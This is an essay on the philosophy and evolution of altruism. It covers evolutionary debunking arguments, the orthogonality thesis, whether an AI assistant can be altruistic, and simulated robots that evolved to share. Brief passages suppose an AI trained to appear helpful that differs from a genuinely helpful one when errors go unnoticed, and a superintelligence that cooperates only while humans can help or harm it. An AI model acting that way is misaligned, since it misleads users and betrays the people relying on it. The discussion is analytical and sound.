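This weaker principle is the most plausible candidate for a universally valid reason to help. Other reasons can outweigh it, so Mencius could accept it and still put his father first, and Williams's husband could still save his wife. But Hume would reject it, because it is supposed to apply even to an agent that does not care who is happy.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

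If we believe such a principle only because natural selection gave us the feelings behind it, the fact that it seems obvious may not be good evidence that it is true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this idea against moral realists, who believe that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, even those we would have after careful reflection. Sidgwick understood his axiom to be such a truth.

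Her argument starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People almost everywhere think that they should protect their own lives, do more for their own children than for strangers, and return favours, and that altruism deserves praise. They could have valued countless other things. But a creature that saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would kill its own young, and so would not pass on its values.

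In Street's account, selection shaped our moral judgements indirectly. It first shaped simpler tendencies, such as the pull a chimpanzee may feel to protect its offspring, and these later influenced what people judged to be right. Culture and reflection have changed our judgements a great deal. Still, she thinks that if we had evolved more like social insects, we would probably have seen our own survival as good only insofar as it was useful to the community.

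Realists then have to explain how this history relates to the moral truth, and Street thinks both available answers fail. One answer is that there is no relation. In that case, forming our values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We would need extraordinary luck to arrive, so most of our values are probably mistaken. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because we can examine some values only by relying on others, and selection has influenced those too.

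Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street replies with a simpler explanation. A person who feels that she should return a favour is likely to return it, and this helped our ancestors to reproduce whether or not the feeling was correct. The feeling works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Adding that the feeling was also true does not help to explain why people who had it left more children.

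Street concludes that realism is false, not that nothing is valuable. In her view, what is valuable depends in some way on the attitudes of those who value it. Natural selection then no longer looks like a distorting influence, since there is no independent truth for it to lead us away from.

The weakest part of the argument is probably its biology, which Street describes as speculative. Cofnas points out that kin selection would give each person an impulse to favour *her own* relatives. It isn't obvious how this impulse would become the belief that everybody should favour their own relatives. He also thinks it is far from established that every moral belief comes from the few tendencies Street discusses.

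### Whether impartial benevolence escapes

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accept that Street's argument undermines many ordinary moral beliefs but claim that Sidgwick's axiom survives it. Someone who did as much for strangers as for her own children would tend to leave fewer descendants, so selection should have worked against the axiom. They conclude that we accept it because we can reason. Selection favoured reasoning because it helped our ancestors to survive, but the ability came as a package. The same ability lets people do advanced mathematics, which was of no use on the savannah, and it may also let them recognise moral truths that do nothing for their survival.

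Sidgwick had already given a similar answer to Darwin, who suggested that if people had evolved like hive bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. According to Crisp, Sidgwick replied that Darwin's example might cast doubt on particular common-sense duties, but not on a principle as abstract as doing the most good.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer then use evolution to argue against egoism. Natural selection explains very well why we would put ourselves first, so the fact that egoism seems reasonable is poor evidence for it. If they are right, only Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence is left, and the dualism disappears.

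However, selection doesn't favour pure egoism either. Crisp notes that we should expect it to produce concern for oneself and one's relatives, which falls between egoism and impartiality. If a principle becomes more credible because evolution would not have produced it, then egoism becomes more credible too. But Crisp now finds egoism the less secure of the two, for a different reason. He imagines one planet of rational beings who throw away something good for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. The first planet's inhabitants seem to him more likely to be irrational.

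Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, makes a more damaging objection. Sidgwick's axiom requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. For that we need other beliefs, above all the belief that pain is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants.

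If an evolutionary origin discredits our preference for our own children, it also discredits our belief that suffering is bad, which leaves impartial benevolence with nothing to promote. But if we may keep the belief about suffering because it still seems true after careful thought, parents may keep the belief that they should favor their own children for the same reason.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if evolution can explain every theory of what is good for people, this doesn't count against any one of them more than the others, and we can go back to our earlier reasons for preferring one. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. When they discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should stop assuming that he is great rather than go back to arguing about why.

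His objection seems to succeed. It shows that de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't use evolution to discredit partiality without also discrediting other parts of utilitarianism. It doesn't show that impartial benevolence is mistaken, because debunking arguments affect only our grounds for a belief, not its truth.

### Impartial concern as a by-product

Even if selection did not favour impartial concern directly, the concern might be a side effect of something it did favour, like the "misfiring" that could explain gifts to distant children. Reputation may have helped make the habit of kindness so general. People who are kind by habit earn trust without having to calculate when helping will benefit them, so they avoid the mistakes that sometimes expose those who help only for their own benefit.

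Reputation could also explain why moral principles seem self-evident. Cofnas draws on a suggestion by the philosopher Richard Joyce that the rewards of a good reputation are often distant and hard to foresee, so people who treated morality as one desire among many would too often give in to temptation. Selection may therefore have favoured people who experience moral rules as commands that override their other desires. If so, almost any moral belief will seem obviously true to the person who holds it, and Sidgwick's confidence in his axiom doesn't set it apart from other moral beliefs.

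Cofnas's own explanation combines empathy, self-interest, a wish to be consistent, and a tendency to be more open to outsiders when life is safe and prosperous. He notes that Jeremy Bentham first explicitly formulated the utilitarian version of the principle in England in 1780. Britain was then rich and hard to invade, and European nations were doing more business with each other, so people had unusually little to fear from outsiders and much to gain from them.

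De Lazari-Radek and Singer could object that impartial concern is much older and more widespread than this. They count the Golden Rule, which appears in Christian, Jewish, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist texts, as evidence that careful thinkers in separate traditions reached something like Sidgwick's axiom. But a rule against doing to others what you would hate done to you does not require you to give everyone's good equal weight, and it leaves out animals, which Sidgwick's principle includes. Cofnas suggests that teachers in different places simply found that people behave better when asked to imagine themselves in another's position. Crisp also doubts that these traditions support utilitarianism.

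Nobody has shown that any of these histories is correct, and Cofnas describes his own as an account of how the belief *could* have arisen. These histories are still enough to answer de Lazari-Radek and Singer, whose argument depends on there being no plausible explanation of the belief except that people discovered a truth by reasoning. Hauskeller adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own account supplies another explanation, because if the belief is a by-product of a general ability to reason, we can explain why people hold it without assuming that it is true.

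The comparison with mathematics is a partial defence, since theorems are by-products of the same ability and we don't doubt them for that reason. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and engineers use the results to build bridges that stand up. If someone doubts Sidgwick's axiom, we can do little more than ask her to think about it again.

Cofnas goes further and argues that belief in the axiom is unjustified. He compares it to believing in God because of a vision during a near-death experience. Scientists haven't settled what causes such visions, but he argues that they don't justify the belief because hallucination could explain them. William FitzPatrick objects that explaining a moral belief without moral truths undermines the belief only if the explanation is correct, and realists deny that it is. Cofnas replies that people who believe in something extra, such as moral truths,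 need to give a reason for believing in it.

How much this matters depends on what else supports the axiom. If it rests only on a feeling of certainty, a plausible account of where that feeling came from is a serious problem. An argument such as Nagel's would give it further support, since an argument is no worse because of the history of the person who thought of it. But our sense of what is obvious would also influence how we judge his premises.

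### Where the two accounts conflict

The biological and philosophical accounts mostly address different questions. Explaining how kindness evolved does not settle whether anyone has a reason to be kind, and proving that everyone has such a reason would not explain why people are capable of caring.

They conflict over our evidence. If selection and its side effects fully explain why impartial benevolence seems right to us, then the fact that it seems right isn't evidence that it is. They may also conflict over how we came to believe it, since Singer credits reasoning with extending concern to strangers, while Cofnas credits empathy, trade and security. Singer and Cofnas could both be partly right, because people may need some sympathy for outsiders before an argument about how to treat them has any effect.

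Street's conclusion would change little for human beings. Most people care at least somewhat about others, so they would have reasons to help even if those reasons depended on their attitudes. The conclusion would matter much more for an agent that had never shared those attitudes.

### Minds without our ancestry

Suppose such an agent could reason perfectly well. If Sidgwick's axiom is true, the agent has the same reason to relieve a child's pain that we have. If Street or Hume is right, it has a reason only if helping the child fits with something it values. Nagel's argument is harder to apply because it starts from an agent that sees its own pain as a reason to act. An agent that felt no pain and did not mind what happened to it would not accept that first step.

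Even if a rational agent had a reason to be altruistic, it might not act on it. People often fail to act on reasons they accept. A smoker may sincerely agree that she should stop and still light another cigarette. Likewise, a machine might be able to explain better than any philosopher why suffering is bad, yet have no tendency to prevent it.

The orthogonality thesis, which addresses this second question, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, explains that a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas most people want money only for what it can buy. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. A machine could therefore be highly intelligent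 and want only to make paperclips. It might study ethics to predict what people will do, and use what it learned to get more wire for paperclips.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would be impractical to build. These claims about what is possible imply that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but they don't establish how likely a machine is to be kind, which presumably depends on how people design and train it.

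The orthogonality thesis is compatible with there being a reason that applies to every agent, because a superintelligence could know about that reason and ignore it. Nagel would call such a machine irrational, because he thinks that fully accepting a reason includes being disposed to act on it. But the machine could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, since it would be very good at achieving its goals. Much of the apparent disagreement between Nagel and Bostrom comes from using "rational" and "intelligent" for different abilities.

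Dung notes that rejecting the orthogonality thesis requires holding that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals an agent can have. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon observe that even human beings can step back and ask whether their goals are reasonable, which suggests that a superintelligence could too. But being able to question a goal doesn't determine the answer. If the paperclip machine judged a change of goals by how many paperclips would result, it would keep its current goal. It would decide otherwise only if it already valued something else, or if recognising a moral truth could motivate it independently of its existing goals. Hume denied that reason can motivate anyone in this way.

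The artificial intelligence researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa is more hopeful. *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (Yamakawa, 2024) describes an ethical outlook that is altruistic and universal in scope. It values all sentient beings (those that can feel), whether or not they are useful to the superintelligence. Yamakawa accepts that, given the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence is not guaranteed to develop this outlook, but he considers two ways it might and concludes that this is a realistic prospect.

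A superintelligence might become altruistic because it needs to survive in a society. Like reciprocity, this need gives it a reason to be good only to those who can help or harm it. A machine that no longer needed us would lose that reason. It might by then have acquired a sincere concern for others, as people may have during evolution, but only if something about how it learns produced that concern. Many sentient beings, such as chickens, have also never been in a position to threaten or reward anyone, so a superintelligence could cooperate with every government without caring about them.

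The other way is for the superintelligence to explore values for itself. In a later paper, *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) uses the term "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" for the idea that advanced systems may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. We might expect such convergence if Sidgwick was right and recognising a moral truth can change what an agent wants. If Street is right, the result will depend on the values the superintelligence starts with.

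Convergence among agents with independent origins and very different initial values would be good evidence for universal validity. Language models do not meet those conditions. The human writing they learn from includes the Golden Rule and quite possibly Sidgwick, so a model that recommends impartial benevolence may only be repeating what people have written.

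## Conceptual analysis: what a machine would need to be altruistic in the human sense

A language model that only repeats human moral opinions can benefit people. Whether its help is altruistic depends on what "altruistic" means. In conceptual analysis, we try to work out that meaning by testing proposed definitions against clear cases. This can establish what would count as altruism in a machine, but not whether any particular machine meets the standard.

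### Whether the senses share a core

One-way help is too broad a standard for comparing altruism in humans and machines. Clavien and Chapuisat call it the common denominator of most definitions of altruism, but it also includes cases that nobody would call altruistic. In *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) imagine someone who forgets a treasured book on a bus, where another passenger finds it, takes it home and enjoys it. The owner's loss benefits a stranger, but only because the owner was careless.

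Requiring an intention to help would exclude the forgetful owner, but it would also exclude the ant that seals its nest from the outside. Biologists can include the ant by adding conditions about reproduction, but those conditions have nothing to do with why the student took the shocks.

In *Can altruism be unified?*, Ramsey (2015) concludes that altruism has no essence. One response would be to treat "altruism" like "bank", as a word with several separate meanings that we should avoid confusing. Ramsey (2013) raised this option in a conference abstract, along with the one he came to prefer, which is to place all the concepts in a common framework he calls an "altruism space".

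We could roughly rate any helpful act by how much the helper loses, how much the recipient gains, and how far concern for the recipient explains the act. The ant would score very high on loss and zero on concern. A sick man who gives away a theatre ticket he can't use would score zero on loss and possibly high on concern. A language model that gives good advice would score high on benefit and close to zero on loss, but people would dispute its score for concern. Its scores would partly resemble those of both the ant and the sick man, but would not closely match either.

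Such a space lets us compare different kinds of helper without first agreeing on which ones are altruists. Ramsey also hopes it will raise new questions about how the space can be filled, and machines may fill parts that no animal occupies. But the space doesn't show where altruism in the human sense begins.

*Defining Altruism*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, compared 30 definitions from scholarly books. Twenty-one required the helper to act intentionally, and none denied that this was necessary. The definitions differed much more on cost. Twelve required the helper to bear some cost or risk, three required only that the helper not benefit, and nine had no such requirement. The review left out books on biological altruism, so its results apply only to the human sense.

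### A word that also praises

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act cruel, for example, describes it and condemns it. Schefczyk and Peacock argue that "altruistic" is often thick too, but expresses approval. If a woman called a man an altruist for helping Nazi war criminals to escape, her listeners would assume that she approved of what he did. They might object to the word even if he had risked his life for nothing in return.

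Schefczyk and Peacock conclude that an altruistic act must be morally permissible but not owed. They think permissibility alone is too weak a requirement. If a man keeps a contract that has turned out badly for him, although he could safely have broken it, people wouldn't normally call this altruism, because he owed it to the other party. They also think it would be too strong to require that the act be especially praiseworthy. Someone might spend so much time helping others that she never finishes a novel that would have done more good. Her help may still be altruistic, even though it isn't the best use of her time.

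This probably excludes too much. The man who keeps his contract may fail to be altruistic simply because he is thinking about his promise rather than the other person's good. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue a drowning child, but he may dive in because he wants the child to live, and it would be odd to deny that his motive is altruistic.

If altruism is a thick concept, meaning that the word praises as well as describes, some of the disagreement about machines is about praise. Two people could agree on what a machine does and how it works, yet disagree about whether to call it altruistic because only one of them thinks it deserves admiration. The praise also makes the word easy to misuse, since a company that sells an assistant has an interest in customers thinking the assistant is kind. Montemayor (2023), in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the computer scientist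 Melanie Mitchell's warning about "wishful mnemonics", in which researchers name parts of their systems after human abilities without showing that the systems have them.

Schefczyk and Peacock accept that people can also use the word "altruistic" purely as a description. We can therefore set the praise aside for now and ask which facts about a machine would make the description true.

### An hour's work on a medical appeal

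Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a woman's treatment, and she asks an AI assistant to help her appeal. The assistant is a language model with tools for searching and editing documents. It spends an hour reading her policy and her doctor's notes, finds a clause the insurer overlooked, and drafts a letter that wins the appeal. It does this because its developers trained it to help.

If a neighbour who barely knew the woman had given up an hour of her evening to do the same work, we would probably call the neighbour altruistic. Philosophers have suggested several things the neighbour has that the assistant may lack: a motive, interests of her own, feelings, a character no designer gave her, and the freedom to say no.

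### Motive

To want the patient to get her treatment, the neighbour had to be able to think about the patient. Philosophers call the capacity of a mental state to be about something "intentionality", a term that covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions.

The American philosopher John Searle held that computers have only "derived" intentionality, which comes from people. A shopping list is about milk because someone wrote it to remind herself to buy milk, whereas her thought about milk doesn't need anyone to interpret it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English, although he knows no Chinese. People send in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out which characters to send back. His answers might be perfect, but he would not understand them. Since a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, he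 concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. If he is right, the assistant's letter is about the patient's illness only for the people who read it, and the assistant can't want her to recover.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that even if he memorised the rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, he would still not understand Chinese.

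Functionalists reject Searle's assumption that understanding needs something more than the right organisation. They define a desire by what causes it, how it combines with beliefs, and what behaviour it produces. On this view, a machine has a desire if one of its internal states plays the same causal role, whatever the machine is made of. Searle objected that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a simulated calculation is still a calculation. The dispute therefore depends on whether a simulated desire is still a desire, which the thought experiment doesn't settle.

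Daniel Dennett argued that all human intentionality is derived. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate inside a robot until then. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years, so it must make plans that its owner could not foresee. Searle would have to call its goals derived, because it exists to serve its owner. But Dennett argued that if natural selection built humans to preserve their genes, then human goals are derived in the same way. Human goals are still real, so the robot's could be too.

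Dennett's account of belief and desire depends on prediction. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. A chess player does this when she assumes the computer wants to protect its queen. Dennett thought that if such predictions work reliably across many situations, there is no further fact about whether the thing *really* has the desires.

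Critics say that this attributes desires too easily, since even a thermostat seems to "want" the room to be warm. But the test is harder to pass when there is a rival explanation. Suppose the patient would prefer a long, indignant letter, but a short, dull one is more likely to win the appeal. An assistant that wants her to be treated should recommend the short letter, while one that training has given only a tendency to please its users should write the long one. An assistant that passed many tests of this kind would have a motive in Dennett's sense, though this would not persuade Searle.

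Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models have internal representations of the world, according to each of the main philosophical theories of representation. But beliefs and desires also have to lead to action in a stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on this inconclusive.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds are more sceptical. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), they suggest that a chatbot plays characters and has no agenda of its own. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person who says she has thought of an object has normally settled on one, but a language model may not have. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

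The assistant's concern for the patient might be equally unsettled. If the insurer had given the same model different instructions, it might have spent an hour writing the letter refusing her treatment. A lawyer may also argue for either side, but presumably has wishes of her own that don't change with the client. Further training can make a model's behaviour more consistent from one conversation to the next, so this objection is weaker for some systems than for others.

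We should also not set the standard too high. *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018) counts any internal state as a desire if it represents a goal to pursue, so someone who helps on a sudden urge, without deliberating, can be an altruist. A cow that gives milk is not one, because it releases the milk by reflex, without representing a goal. The assistant seems less like the cow, because it abandons searches that lead nowhere and rewrites its draft when it finds a better argument, which suggests that something in it represents a goal.

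But an assistant writing a letter for someone might aim only to finish it. Piccinini and Schulz recognise neutral desires, such as wanting to play, which concern neither one's own good nor anyone else's. If an assistant aimed only to complete its tasks, its motive would be neither selfish nor altruistic, even if all its tasks were good.

### Schmid's door button

So far we have assumed that an altruist must desire someone else's good. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, argues that some everyday help doesn't require this desire. He describes how the economist Herbert Gintis stood outside a conference building with his suitcases and couldn't find the button that opened the door. A passer-by pressed it for him and left without waiting for thanks.

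Schmid thinks that if we asked her why she did it, she would probably answer "because he couldn't find it", not "because I wanted to be helpful". He takes this answer at face value. On his account, the *intention* to press the button was hers, since she did it on purpose, but the *desire* that moved her was Gintis's desire to get in. Empathy made her aware of what he wanted, and this awareness gave her a reason to act, just as awareness of her own desires would.

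The way people talk is weak evidence for this. Someone who takes an umbrella "because it's raining" doesn't mention a desire to stay dry, but she surely has one. Schmid tries to answer this objection by adding a colleague who is closer to the button, sees the same problem and does nothing. Since both saw Gintis's difficulty, it can't explain why only one of them helped. Schmid still expects the helper to talk about Gintis, saying that he wanted to get in and that her colleague didn't bother. But we would naturally say that she cared and her colleague didn't, and it isn't clear how caring differs from having a desire for someone else's good. Schmid also admits that he is relying on intuitions about what people would say, because he knows of no research on the question.

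If Schmid is right, the assistant needs less than we thought. The patient has told it what she wants, and her wish could be its reason for writing the letter, even if it has no further desire of its own. But Schmid still requires the helper to have an intention of her own. Someone moved entirely by another person's will would be an "intentional zombie", and her behaviour would be the other person's action. An assistant that merely carried out its users' wishes might fit this description. Schmid also relies on empathy to make other people's wishes matter to the helper, so his account makes it more important whether the assistant can feel.

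### A self with interests

The neighbour put the patient's needs ahead of her own evening, whereas the assistant had no evening to give up and someone else paid for the electricity it used. *Defining the Essence of the Self in Exploring the Notion of Altruism* (Gerardo, Prince and Ngura, 2024) repeats a two-part definition of altruism: concern for another person's interests and a lack of concern for one's own. A machine without interests meets the second part automatically, as a stone does. But we normally think of a lack of concern for one's own interests as an achievement, and it can't be one for something that has no interests to neglect.

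One reply is that pure altruism requires no sacrifice, as the man with the theatre ticket shows. Schefczyk and Peacock disagree, since they require altruists to expect a net cost, even if it never occurs. A woman who rescues someone from a burning house and later receives an unexpectedly large reward still acted altruistically, because she had no reason to expect to gain. But their rule excludes the man with the ticket, who is thinking only of the person who will use the seat, and it is hard to see what his motive lacks. Batson, whose experiments tested human motives, allows altruism to be free of cost.

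However, the sick man has interests, even if they aren't at stake when he calls the theatre, so we can ask whether he would still have called if it had required a sacrifice. Schefczyk and Peacock measure a person's degree of altruism by how large a net loss she is willing to bear. An agent that can't lose anything would have no degree of altruism on this measure, not even a low one.

This seems to be a problem with measuring altruism, not with having it. Many religious believers think God needs nothing and yet loves human beings for their own sake. Whether or not God exists, the idea doesn't seem contradictory. If an agent could really care about the patient, having no needs would not make its care less real. It would only mean that we couldn't admire the agent for overcoming temptation and would lose our best way of finding out whether it cared.

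Montemayor gives a different reason why needs might matter. He defines autonomous agents as those that rely on their own abilities to satisfy their own goals and needs. If a system's abilities don't serve its own needs, he regards it as only a simulation of intelligence, even if it performs as well as a human or better. The assistant fails this standard before the question of altruism arises, because nothing it does for the patient meets a need of its own.

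This standard may be right for living things, whose abilities evolved because they met the organism's needs. It is less convincing as a requirement for every possible agent, since the imagined God would fail it too. But anyone who claims that the assistant cares about the patient still has to explain how anything came to matter to the assistant. Other individuals' welfare can matter to an animal because the animal already has needs and feelings that make things good or bad for it.

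### Feeling

According to Schmid, Comte, who coined the word, regarded altruism as a sentiment, not a way of thinking or acting. Later writers have mostly moved away from this view. Of the 30 definitions compared in the Edinburgh dissertation, 27 described altruism as a kind of action, two as either an action or a feeling, and none as only a feeling. But an action can still depend on a feeling as its motive, as in Batson's theory that empathy makes people want to help.

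The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) that today's machines don't care about what they do because nothing is at stake for them. A living body has to keep conditions such as its temperature and energy within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and an animal senses how well it is doing through feelings such as hunger and pain. Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors. These robots could detect damage to themselves and would have to act to keep working. Man and Damasio think such robots might develop something equivalent to feelings, and they expect that a robot would behave well towards others if its feelings depended on theirs.

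The assistant has no body to maintain, so by this account it probably doesn't care about the patient or anything else. But vulnerability alone would not make it altruistic, because a machine that had to protect itself might care only about itself. Even linking its feelings to other people's might produce only the kind of helper that Batson tried to rule out in his experiments, one that helps to stop its own distress and would be just as satisfied to get away from the person who is suffering.

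In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a man who used to enjoy helping people but is now so absorbed in his own grief that he no longer feels for them. He still makes himself help because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's help had true moral worth only now, when no inclination prompted it. Most people would not go that far, but they may well agree that the man deserves credit for helping when he feels nothing for those he helps.

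It is less clear that he is altruistic. If his ultimate aim is to do his duty, he promotes the other person's good only because a principle requires it. Kant would probably have said that doing his duty includes aiming at the other person's good, since he thought we have a duty to make other people's happiness one of our ends. A man who has done this wants them to be well for their own sake, whatever he feels. The example therefore supports the claim that altruism doesn't require sympathy at the time of acting, as long as something else makes the other person's welfare an end.

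But Kant's man is cold because of his own grief, so he knows what it is to suffer. A closer comparison to a machine without feelings might be a surgeon born unable to feel pain. She could still take great care to spare her patients pain, because she knows how much they hate it. This suggests that a helper need not have felt the particular thing she wants to prevent. But unlike the machine, the surgeon knows what it is like to hate something.

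Whether this matters depends partly on what a desire is. According to Schmid, some philosophers treat desires as dispositions to behave in certain ways, while others think a desire must be something its owner could in principle be conscious of. On the first view, the assistant could want the patient to recover without feeling anything. On the second, a machine that could never be conscious could never want anything, so it would lack a motive as well as sympathy.

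### Origin

One might argue that if anyone was altruistic towards the patient, it was the people who designed the assistant. When a town builds a ramp to its library, wheelchair users thank the council rather than the ramp itself. Similarly, the assistant's developers adjusted the model until it helped people, so its help carries out their purpose, which may be kind or may be to sell subscriptions.

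The usual reply is that human kindness also comes from outside, since nobody chooses their genes or the parents who raise them. Piccinini and Schulz describe several ways a person can acquire a desire to help. She may be born disposed to feel an urge to soothe a crying baby. She may learn to help because other people reward it, or she may adopt the norms of her society and come to follow them even when no reward is likely.

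*The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* classifies the processes that produce desires by what natural selection favoured them for, and counts a process that selection did not favour at all as neutral. None of these origins rules out altruism, since even the kind the paper calls "non-classical" is an ultimate desire to help. If a language model has any desires, its training would presumably belong in the neutral class, but the desires themselves could still be altruistic.

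One obvious difference between training and evolution is that developers have purposes and natural selection does not. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele tests whether this matters by imagining a goddess who assembles a fertilised human egg so that it will grow into a man who performs a particular act thirty years later. Some philosophers think the man can't be responsible for an act that the goddess planned. Others reply that he thinks and decides like anyone else, and is no less responsible than if the same egg had formed by chance.

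Suppose the planned act is to help a sick stranger with her paperwork. Both sides can agree that the man cares about her, since the goddess carries out her plan through his concern. They disagree only about how much credit he deserves. The ramp, however, cares about no one, and that would be true even if a landslide had formed it. So the origin of the assistant's helpfulness doesn't show that the assistant lacks an altruistic motive, although its designers may deserve much of the praise.

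According to Schefczyk and Peacock, John Stuart Mill held that a desire to live for others has moral worth only if a person formed it autonomously, rather than by adapting to power, public opinion or convention. The philosopher Jean Hampton similarly criticised selflessness in women when it helps to keep them in inferior positions. Training a model on human approval looks very much like the pressure Mill had in mind. But much human kindness would also fail his test, since many people are kind because their parents and neighbours expected it of them.

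People can reconsider what they learned as children. A daughter who grew up serving everyone else may decide at forty that she has done enough, or that she would have chosen this life anyway. A language model can discuss whether its training was good, but the discussion doesn't normally change the internal settings that training produced, so the next person to start a conversation will usually encounter the same dispositions.

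How a habit formed is also evidence of what kind of habit it is. Training on human approval could produce an assistant that aims to help or one that aims to appear helpful. The two would behave alike wherever the people judging the answers could tell good help from bad. They would differ when, for example, the assistant found a mistake in the letter that the patient would never notice. Parents face the same uncertainty about a child they have praised for sharing, but they can draw on their own experience of being children.

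### Freedom to refuse

If the neighbour had helped because someone threatened her, we would not call her help a gift. It may seem that the assistant could never give anything either, because its training left it no choice. Schefczyk and Peacock's claim that altruism is not owed lends some support to this view. They draw on Mill's idea that a duty is something others may exact from us like a debt. Users normally expect an assistant to do what they ask, and many have paid for it.

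The trouble with this argument is that some of the best people also couldn't have refused. A mother who sees her child fall into a river may be unable to stand and watch, and we don't think less of her love for that reason. Harry Frankfurt gave a more general argument in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Suppose a man decides by himself to do something, unaware that someone else would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. He could not have avoided doing it, but since the other person never stepped in, he seems as responsible as if he had been alone.

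If somebody had been waiting outside to make the neighbour write the letter, but she wrote it because she was worried about the patient, her act would still be altruistic. Its altruism depends on why she helped, even if some other options were closed to her. A threat undermines altruism when it becomes her reason for helping.

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and in August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. But if training means that a model's help isn't freely given, the same is true of its refusals, so adding refusals alone would not make its help any more of a gift.

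A better question is whether the assistant responds to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process of their own that would respond to good reasons to act differently. Suppose the assistant finds that the doctor's notes are forged, or the patient writes that she no longer wants the treatment. A machine that kept writing the appeal would be following a routine. If it stopped, and also stopped in other cases where the letter would do the patient no good, its help would depend on whether there was a reason to give it. This would be some evidence that the assistant was aiming at her good and not merely at finishing the letter.

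The neighbour could also have refused just because she wanted a quiet evening. An assistant with no interests of its own might refuse to protect the patient or someone else, but it could not refuse for its own sake. When we thank a person for her time, we usually have in mind that she could have refused for her own sake.

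## Artificial evolution and trained agents: helping produced from scratch

A language model learns from people who already help one another, so its helpfulness can't show how helping might arise in a machine without human examples to copy. Researchers have also built much simpler agents that start out behaving at random and come to help each other through simulated evolution or training. Because the researchers set the conditions, they know how much the helper loses by each act of help and who benefits, which is rarely possible with animals or people.

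### Robots that evolved to share

Waibel and colleagues modelled their simulated robots on a real one called Alice, which is two centimetres wide and four tall. Eight robots and eight food items started in a square arena 50 centimetres across, with one white wall and three black ones. A robot that pushed an item to the white wall could either keep the points or give them all to the other seven robots in equal shares.

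Each robot had four sensors for detecting food and other robots, and two for seeing the walls. The sensors fed a small neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Two of the network's outputs set the speeds of the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot shared the food it delivered. The robot had 33 genes, one for each connection in the network. Each gene was a number from 0 to 255 that set the strength of its connection.

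A population had 200 such groups, or 1,600 robots. After ten one-minute trials, the computer picked genomes for the next generation, and a robot with twice as many points had twice the chance of passing on its genome. The computer also occasionally combined two genomes or changed a gene at random. It repeated this for 500 generations, which would have been impossible with real robots. In earlier work, though, the researchers had loaded evolved genomes into real robots and seen similar behaviour.

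To control relatedness, the researchers varied the mix of clones in each group of eight robots. Eight copies of one robot gave a relatedness of 1. Seven copies of one robot and one of another gave 0.75, because on average three-quarters of a robot's group-mates had its exact genome. Eight robots picked at random gave 0. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations.

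Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when relatedness is greater than the cost divided by the benefit (*r* > *c*/*b*). Suppose a kept item is worth 1 point to the robot that delivers it, and a shared item is worth 4 points to the others together, so *c*/*b* is 0.25. If relatedness is 0.75, on average 3 of the 4 points go to copies of the sharer's genome, which is more than the 1 point it gave up. Under these conditions the robots evolved to share nearly everything. Now suppose relatedness is 0.25 and a kept item is worth 3 points, so *c*/*b* is 0.75. On average only 1 of the 4 points goes to copies of the sharer's genome, which is less than the 3 points it gave up. Under these conditions the robots evolved to keep nearly everything, although they had the same bodies, sensors and task.

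The rule predicted the result in the other combinations too. When *r* was exactly equal to *c*/*b*, selection favored neither sharing nor keeping. The average proportion of items shared stayed at about half, where it had started, but varied a good deal between populations by chance. At the lowest *c*/*b*, a shared item was worth a hundred times as much to the group as a kept one. Related robots shared a great deal, but unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even though all of them would have earned far more if they had all shared.

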